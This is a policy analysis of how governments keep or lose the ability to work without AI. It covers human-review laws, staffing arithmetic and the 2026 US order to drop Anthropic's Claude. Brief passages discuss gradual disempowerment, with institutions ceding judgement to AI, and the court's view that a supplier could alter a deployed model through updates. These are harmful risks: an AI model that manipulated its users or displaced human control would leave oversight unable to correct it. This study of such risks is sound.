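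Compliance depends mainly on each agency's chief AI officer, who can grant waivers but must report them to OMB within 30 days. Agencies must also publish a summary of each waiver. OMB can ask for evidence of compliance, but the memo creates no rights for the public, so an applicant cannot sue an agency solely for violating it. Outside auditors are a stronger check because they can find tools that OMB does not know about. For example, the Government Accountability Office's 2026 audit of the Internal Revenue Service found AI tools missing from the agency's own list.

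### Benefits decisions reserved for civil servants

Some older American rules come closer to requiring staff. The federal unemployment benefit and food aid programmes, which the states run, reserve certain tasks for "merit staff", civil servants hired for ability and protected from political pressure. Congress added this requirement for unemployment agencies in 1939, after reports of delayed payments and incompetent political appointees.

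*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) shows that federal agencies have interpreted the rules, which were written for human staff, inconsistently since software began to do the same work. In January 2021 the Labor Department told states that only merit staff may analyse the facts of a claim to decide eligibility, make the decision or advise a claimant about it, and expressly banned automated findings of fraud. Yet in its 2012 handbook the Department accepts that some states decide limited issues, such as whether a claimant was available for work, without an official, provided the facts allow only one conclusion. A state could therefore follow either document and claim to be complying.

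In food aid, only merit staff may interview applicants or certify that they qualify. According to a study for the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge, this means that a worker must make the final decision in every case, though software may organise the information beforehand. The agency's more recent guidance on AI relies mainly on another rule, which requires states to report major changes, such as a substantial increase in automation, but doesn't itself prevent them.

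Federal agencies have enforced these requirements, but slowly. The Labor Department found Michigan in violation only after the state had stopped making fraud decisions automatically. In 2009 the Food and Nutrition Service criticised states for using private firms to help people apply, and allowed only merit staff to do tasks involving contact with clients. It loosened that restriction in 2017 and 2020.

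The pandemic exposed a conflict between staffing rules and deadlines. Some states received up to 33 times their normal number of unemployment claims. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by only 42% between 2020 and 2021. Ho and colleagues report that states had to break either the federal deadlines or the staffing rules as they understood them, and that many turned to AI tools.

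They propose requiring agencies to measure how often people and software make wrong decisions. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, the procedure that the government owes someone depends partly on the risk of a mistaken decision. An agency that has never measured its error rate does not know that risk. They therefore conclude that adopting AI without evaluation is probably unlawful, but no court has yet settled the question in those terms.

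Measuring the software's accuracy would protect an agency's ability to check its decisions, since scoring them requires people who know the right answers. It would do less to protect the agency's ability to operate without the software, because a few dozen experts can assess a sample of claims but cannot process a state's caseload in an outage.

### New York: jobs protected and reviews repealed

New York's Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act, or LOADinG Act, originally required meaningful human review when state agencies used automated systems for certain functions. Agencies also had to assess the effects of those systems and could not use them to displace employees. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* summarises this version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2024.

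The human review requirement never took effect. Lawmakers repealed it in February 2025, ten months before its start date. They restored a version in December 2025 and repealed that version on 13 February 2026 (BillTrack50). The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical account by a conservative think tank, traces these changes to private negotiations between the governor and legislative leaders, which left little public record of the reasons.

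The New York State Senate (2026) bill that became the current law kept the job protections and extended them beyond state agencies to schools, public universities and local governments. The use of AI may not result in dismissals, shorter hours, lower pay or the "transfer of existing duties and functions" from employees to an AI system. These protections expire on 1 July 2028. A related rule requires employers to list on their websites any tools that automate decisions about employment, according to *Legislative Victory* (2026), a notice from the public employees' union CSEA.

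The ban on transferring duties may preserve more manual capacity than a right to human review, although that was not its stated purpose. If clerks must keep deciding ordinary claims, they stay practiced and the agency has people who can work without the AI. But nothing requires the agency to test them, maintain paper forms or give them the power to overrule other software.

The protection also applies only to harm that results from AI. An agency that cuts staff because its budget has shrunk could argue that AI was not the cause. Michigan officials gave a similar reason for the 2012 layoffs.

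The Manhattan Institute objects that the law prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now perform, and so prevents almost any productivity gain. It points out that the ban on transferring duties applies even when nobody loses a job. The lost productivity matters where routine work delays payments. But the claim is too sweeping, because the institute itself reads the law as covering only AI whose predictions, recommendations or decisions directly affect the public. A drafting assistant may fall outside that definition if an employee remains responsible for the text. The institute replies that managers will avoid even permitted uses for fear of a dispute.

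Such a dispute would probably go to the Public Employment Relations Board, which handles public-sector labour conflicts. The Manhattan Institute found no formal case under the act, though complaints often stay private for a year or more. In September 2025 CSEA filed a complaint against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office over software that entered case data, work that had earned its members overtime. The act did not yet protect those employees, so the union relied on bargaining law and its contract.

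In April 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the state had no working inventory of its AI systems and no process for monitoring compliance with the human oversight rules in its general AI policy. Unions have a reason to pursue a lost overtime shift, but an applicant who receives a poor review may never find out that the rules required a better one.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

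Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a benefit or a loan. However, a national law can authorise these decisions if it contains suitable safeguards, so a government can usually create an exception for its own agencies.

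A decision signed by a person can still count as automated under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an official who routinely accepts a system's recommendations may not count as the decision-maker. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can order an agency to stop an unlawful practice, but each country chooses whether to let them fine public bodies.

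The EU's AI Act deals more directly with people's capacity to check automated decisions. It classes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires makers to design this software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the agency using it to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An examiner in Michigan had little authority to reject a fraud finding, and an agency with the same arrangement would have trouble complying with Article 26.

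These duties do not apply yet. A change to EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until then, no authority can penalise an agency for not meeting them.

The EU's continuity duties are in a separate law, the NIS2 directive on cyber security. It requires central government bodies, among others, to manage their backups and plan for disaster recovery and crises. Countries may extend it to local authorities and decide whether public bodies can face fines. An agency could meet much of NIS2 with a second data centre and a tested recovery plan, even if none of its clerks could decide a claim on paper. South Korea took the same approach when it set a one-hour recovery goal after the 2025 fire.

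The UK loosened its rules in 2025. It had kept Article 22 of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act replaced it with a general permission for automated decisions, subject to safeguards. The agency must tell the person about a significant decision, let them comment on it or contest it, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive information such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. The data protection regulator enforces the rules. They don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so disputes are likely over how much checking is enough.

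British law on continuity is weaker for government departments. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as ministers introduced it in November 2025, would extend security duties to data centres and large IT suppliers but not to government departments. It would therefore not have required the Department for Work and Pensions to have a substitute ready when it took down its online services in November 2026.

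### Software that does not count as AI

Michigan's fraud system, Denmark's debt collection system and Canada's Phoenix were all ordinary software that followed fixed rules, so several of the new laws would not have covered them.

Both OMB memos exclude systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". They also cover only federal agencies, so they do not apply to the state offices that run unemployment benefits and food aid. New York's job protections rely on a definition that also excludes basic automation and rule-based systems, as the Manhattan Institute notes. An agency there could perhaps replace a clerk with a rule-based system even if the law stopped it from using a language model for the same task.

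The New York State Senate's original *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* was much broader. It defined an automated decision-making system as any software that uses algorithms, computational models or AI to "automate, support, or replace human decision-making". Michigan's system would have met that definition.

Canada's directive expressly includes rule-based systems, and Europe's Article 22 depends on whether a decision is automated, whatever the technology. These broader definitions are better for preserving a manual fallback, because staff lose practice when software takes over a task, even if the software cannot learn.

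### Is a right to human review empty without staff?

Critics of a right to human review argue that it changes little if nobody has the time or knowledge to carry out the review. An agency can appoint a reviewer who confirms the software's answer in two minutes, then send the applicant a letter that looks like a fresh decision. The review of Michigan's fraud cases supports this concern, since the agency later withdrew 44% of the findings in cases it had referred to an investigator.

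Reserving decisions for people does not guarantee that the decisions will be good. In 2023, states handled nearly half of all food aid denials improperly or without adequate notice, according to Ho and colleagues, even though the rules reserved certification for merit staff. It is unclear how much overwork, poor training, complicated rules or old software contributed to those failures, so the figure is weak evidence that more automation would have done better.

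Supporters reply that an enforceable right forces agencies to keep staff, because someone has to answer the requests. The hypothetical claims office shows how. Its software settles 9,500 claims a day, and its 50 caseworkers are fully occupied with 500 others. If 2% of the people whose claims go to software ask for a person instead, that makes

9,500 × 0.02 = 190 extra claims a day

If each caseworker handles ten claims a day, the office needs 19 more caseworkers. If it hires none, 19,000 claims will be waiting after 100 working days, which is 38 days' work for the entire staff. Managers then have to hire, make the option harder to use or break the rule.

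A law requiring a human alternative will lead an agency to hire staff only if it closes off the agency's other options. It needs a deadline, so that the agency can't leave requests in a queue, and a ban on hardship waivers, so that the agency can't use its own staff cuts as an excuse. Applicants also need to know that the right exists and have a court or regulator that will enforce it. M-24-10 required timely review and a prominent opt-out, but it allowed hardship waivers and gave applicants no right to sue.

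Rhode Island is the best example of legal pressure bringing staff back. It began hiring caseworkers again after a lawsuit over missed food aid deadlines, but long queues at its offices were also a reason to hire, so the lawsuit may not fully explain the change. The law also only set a deadline, which another state might have met with more software. During the pandemic, deadlines helped push states towards AI.

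An agency bound by both a deadline and a staffing rule has little choice but to hire, provided it can pay for the staff and find them in time. Even if the Labor Department had enforced both rules in 2020, that would not have produced thousands of trained examiners within weeks. Such rules are more useful in ordinary years, when an agency can recruit gradually and new staff can learn from experienced colleagues.

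Even where the right works, it preserves an agency's ability to check its software better than its ability to operate without it. The 19 extra caseworkers would stay in practice by deciding ordinary claims from start to finish, and they would notice when the software treated similar claims differently. But in an outage, the full team of 69 could decide only 690 of the day's 10,000 claims, or about 7%, compared with 5% before.

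A law meant to preserve operating capacity would have to state how much work an agency must be able to do without its main system. For example, it could require a claims office to show once a year that it can find, decide and pay its 400 most urgent claims in a day with that system switched off. An auditor could watch the exercise and count the payments.

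## Could dependence on AI in government become irreversible?

In most of the cases so far, agencies lost their manual fallback one at a time and later recovered part of it. Some researchers fear that AI could make the loss permanent across a whole government. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agencies hand functions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than staff.
2. The people who did the work leave, and their skills go with them.
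3. Rebuilding those skills takes longer than the public can go without the service.
4. Many agencies depend on the same few AI suppliers, so they cannot easily turn to another supplier or to one another.
5. Governments therefore could not withdraw from AI even if they wished to.

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) come close to this argument in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They use principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) that it cannot fully supervise. The standard theory assumes that the principal sets the terms and can take the work back. Wuttke and colleagues argue that an agency loses this power once AI has replaced its experts, because it no longer has the skills to do the work and has already spent the money. They call this "failure by success", because early savings encourage agencies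 to use more AI while hiding how dependent they have become. This part of their paper is theoretical, and their data concern public opinion.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) predicts that once AI decides better than people in most areas of life, relying on human judgement will stop making sense and skills such as critical thinking will fade. He assumes that the AI acts in people's interests, and compares humanity's position to that of an adult under a legal guardian. He builds on the idea, cited from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), that institutions will come to prefer AI's decisions to human ones.

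In Krook's version of irreversible dependence, people could withdraw for a while but would have no good reason to. If software makes half as many mistakes as caseworkers, a manager who gives the claims back to staff will harm claimants. This argument requires AI to be much better than people, which agencies rarely measure and which was not true of Michigan's fraud software. Krook also assumes that no benefit can make up for lost autonomy. Someone who rejects that assumption might find the same dependence acceptable in exchange for fewer mistakes.

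### How the premises fare against the earlier cases

Agencies sometimes take back functions they have handed over, as Michigan did when it turned off automatic fraud decisions after 22 months. Staff and skills often disappear, as when Canada eliminated about 1,200 pay advisor positions, but US air traffic controllers kept their skills because they still handle every flight. Denmark took about two years to rebuild its debt collection staff and much longer to rebuild its software. Debt collection can be delayed in a way that food aid payments can't. Agencies also share suppliers. Deloitte, for example, built Rhode Island's benefits system and has the contract to replace Michigan's.

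Slow rebuilding of manual capacity can lock a government into an AI system only if the government has to stop using it at once, because the system has failed, the supplier has cut off access, or the system's decisions have turned out to be unlawful or dangerous. In 2015, for example, lawyers told Denmark's tax authority to stop all automatic collection immediately. A government that chooses to leave an AI system can keep it running while it trains people. Canada, for example, still pays its employees through Phoenix while it prepares a replacement.

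### Costly, too slow or impossible

People who call dependence irreversible may mean that a return to human work would be costly, too slow to help, or impossible.

| Return to human work | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly | The agency can do it while it still helps, at a high price | Rhode Island rehired caseworkers after its 2016 software launch |
| Too slow to matter | The agency can do it, but only after the harm is done | Danish debts lapsed while staff were still checking them |
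| Impossible | Something the work needs no longer exists | South Korean officials' files burned with no backup |

Which of these applies to skills depends largely on how many experienced people remain. Suppose the hypothetical claims office wants to grow from 50 caseworkers to the 1,000 it would need to match its software. Each experienced caseworker can train one recruit at a time, and training takes two years, which is about what a US Social Security claims specialist needs. The staff then doubles every two years:

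50 → 100 → 200 → 400 → 800 → 1,600

The office passes 1,000 caseworkers at the fifth doubling, after ten years. If it had kept only 10 caseworkers, it would need seven doublings, or 14 years. If it had kept none, it would depend on finding retired staff or experts from other agencies to teach the recruits.

The office could train people faster by teaching recruits in classes, though trainers would then have less time for claims. It could also aim to decide only the 400 most urgent claims a day, which takes 40 people. An office with 50 already has enough, and one with 10 could reach 40 in four years. Keeping a few experienced people is therefore a cheap way to make sure that a return to manual work, though expensive, remains possible.

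### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to stop using one of its AI suppliers, Anthropic, whose model Claude had been the first that the military allowed on its classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that already relied on it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Less than two weeks earlier, an official had admitted that the military would struggle to replace Anthropic's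 Claude quickly, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

Civilian agencies acted within days. The table is based on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, and NDTV Profit's *US State Department Turns To OpenAI Chatbot* (2026).

| Agency | What Claude did there | First response |
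|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Helped about 100 engineers write code | Moved them to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| State Department | Ran the internal chatbot, StateChat | Switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Health and Human Services | Available to all staff since December 2025 | Disabled it and kept users' histories |
| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned chatbot | Planned to stop; no clear alternative |

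A Treasury spokesman said the move had "proceeded easily". A State Department source told FedScoop that the order had vindicated the decision to base StateChat on several models.

The Pentagon found it harder to give up Claude. An official said in Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. Developers missed Anthropic's coding tool. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting made by the software company Palantir. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with the coding tool. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months.

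The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in that war. Emil Michael, the official in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said that about 90% of the classified work, including all the Maven work, had moved to other models by 10 September. He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

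The Pentagon announced in October that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", more than a month after its own deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* that the delay showed such tools "are not just plug and play". Still, eight months was well short of Saunders's estimate, which suggests a determined agency can speed up certification.

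The withdrawal may not have been complete. Asked on CNBC on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, Michael answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer was narrower than the October statement. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in the year.

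### Conflicting court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts and got different results. On 27 August a California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reported that she rejected the government-wide ban and one of the Pentagon's two supply chain designations, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI vendor.

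On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation 2–1, which allows the Pentagon to keep excluding Claude. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Romanian news report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (Adevărul). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

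Part of the appeals court's reasoning applies to dependence on any AI supplier. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the court still thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. OpenAI, Google and xAI probably also train their models and could send updates, so changing supplier does not remove that risk. The judges also relied on facts specific to Anthropic, such as tasks that Claude had reportedly refused.

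Some civilian agencies bought Claude during the dispute, after Lin temporarily blocked the ban. The Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, and the Energy Department's top IT official said that "everybody wants" it, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). The government-wide withdrawal had partly reversed at these agencies by September.

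### Another supplier instead of human work

The Treasury, the State Department and the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI. FedScoop and NDTV Profit reported that Health and Human Services, NASA and the Federal Housing Finance Agency had stopped using Claude or planned to, but not what their staff used instead. The only clear report of a return to human work is the Pentagon's shift to manual searches, which covers some tasks in the first weeks. No one has published a count of the hours of work that returned to staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at the end of August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to a staff portal that already offered Google's Gemini.

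The order therefore shows that a government can switch AI suppliers within about eight months, even during a war, if rivals are ready to take over, but not whether it could stop using AI altogether.

The test also came early. The military had used Claude only since 2024, so most staff still remembered how to work without it. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. That official could still do the work without Claude, but a new analyst who had always used AI might not know which datasets to search.

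Other events in 2026 support the premise about shared suppliers. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June the government placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, and that the company said it would disable them for all customers. The government lifted the controls a few weeks later. An agency that used only those models would have lost them because of a decision unrelated to its own work.

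### What people think of a welfare office that cannot go back

Governments may come under pressure to withdraw AI only after doing so has become difficult. In a survey experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested how people react to government dependence on AI. They analysed responses from 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, who came from the online panel Prolific and matched the population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three descriptions of public services (tax, welfare and bail decisions) and answered questions after each one.

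For each service, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of a text. In the first version of the welfare text, officials process applications by hand, usually in four to six weeks. In the second, AI decides applications within days and saves money. The other three versions add a drawback to the second: the office has become dependent on the AI, the AI's decisions are hard to challenge, or nobody knows how it makes them.

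Participants in the dependence version read that the office had laid off many officials and that the remaining staff could barely check the AI's decisions. They also read that nobody had the expertise to find out why the AI made systematic errors with self-employed applicants, and that experts warned a return to human assessment would be "nearly impossible". They then rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control over its decisions from 1 to 7.

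| Average rating | Officials | AI with benefits | AI with benefits and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, all three services | 3.21 | 3.71 | 2.70 |
| Trust, welfare only | 2.97 | 3.64 | 2.73 |
| Loss of control, all three services | 4.14 | 4.50 | 5.43 |
| Loss of control, welfare only | 4.24 | 4.47 | 5.44 |

Across the three services, dependence on AI lowered trust and increased the sense of lost control compared with the version in which officials did the work. For welfare alone, the fall in trust from 2.97 to 2.73 was not statistically significant (p = 0.056), but the increase in the sense of lost control was significant. In the versions with a drawback, between 66% and 71% of the answers called for less AI in government.

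The comparison between the two AI versions is more revealing because they differ only in the added passage about dependence. That passage lowered trust in the welfare case by 0.91 points, more than cancelling the gain from faster decisions. But it combines layoffs, errors and the impossibility of going back, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. People might have reacted almost as strongly to an office that made the same errors but could easily rehire its staff.

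The office was also fictional, and the wording included alarming phrases such as "dangerous dependency". The experiment measured how people respond when told that a government is trapped, so it is not evidence that governments do become trapped. Participants also came from an online panel, not a random sample of the population.

In an earlier trial with 301 people, even the favourable description of AI increased participants' agreement that the government could no longer function without it by 0.81 points, about half the effect of the dependence version. People may therefore suspect dependence before anyone warns them, which would give governments some political reason to keep staff while doing so is still cheap.

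### Is human work the right fallback?

A second AI supplier may be a better fallback than staff for keeping a service running. Michael said in March that he wanted several AI companies on the same terms because "I need redundancy", as Fortune (2026) reported. If one supplier is unavailable 1% of the time, an agency loses about 88 hours a year. With two suppliers whose failures are unrelated, both are down for less than an hour. If a tenth of each supplier's downtime has a cause that affects both, the agency loses

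8,760 × (0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009) ≈ 9.5 hours

which is still far better than 88. In the same outages, the 50 caseworkers in the hypothetical office could decide only 5% of the usual claims. Like South Korea's duplicate data centres, a second supplier protects against outages, but almost all the time that remains lost comes from shared causes, such as a common data centre or a government order covering both companies.

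Switching suppliers also works only if the agency has already certified the second model and adapted its prompts, which the Pentagon had to do under pressure. And a second supplier is a weak check on wrong decisions, because two models that follow the same faulty rule, such as Michigan's averaging of wages, will give the same wrong answer. The agency still needs staff who know the law to notice the error, though far fewer than it would need to decide every claim.

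Some functions never had a manual version. The Internal Revenue Service received 177 million tax returns in 2026. Reading each for one minute would take

177,000,000 ÷ 60 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 2,000 staff-years

and someone who reads one return at a time would not notice that 300 of them list the same bank account. If the agency lost the software that searches for such patterns, it could stop searching and return to ordinary audits. That would cost money but restore what it did before, so losing this kind of AI need not trap a government. The trap appears when other decisions come to depend on the function, for example if the agency dismisses its auditors because the software finds more fraud. Agencies can also simplify the task. In an emergency, a benefits office could pay everyone last month's amount instead of recalculating it by hand.

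The last objection is that AI may make relearning faster. A model could explain the rules to a recruit, set practice cases and answer questions that would otherwise interrupt a colleague. If this cut training from two years to one, the office with 50 caseworkers would need five years instead of ten to reach 1,000. If each caseworker could also train three recruits at once, the staff would quadruple every year and pass 1,000 in the third year.

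There is little evidence for or against such gains in government work. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial showed no lasting improvement, but they were using AI to help with the work, not to learn to do it alone. An agency that is giving up AI because it no longer trusts the answers would also have trouble using the same AI to train its staff. It would need a different model, or experienced staff to check the lessons, and a few of those staff would have to be there before the withdrawal begins.
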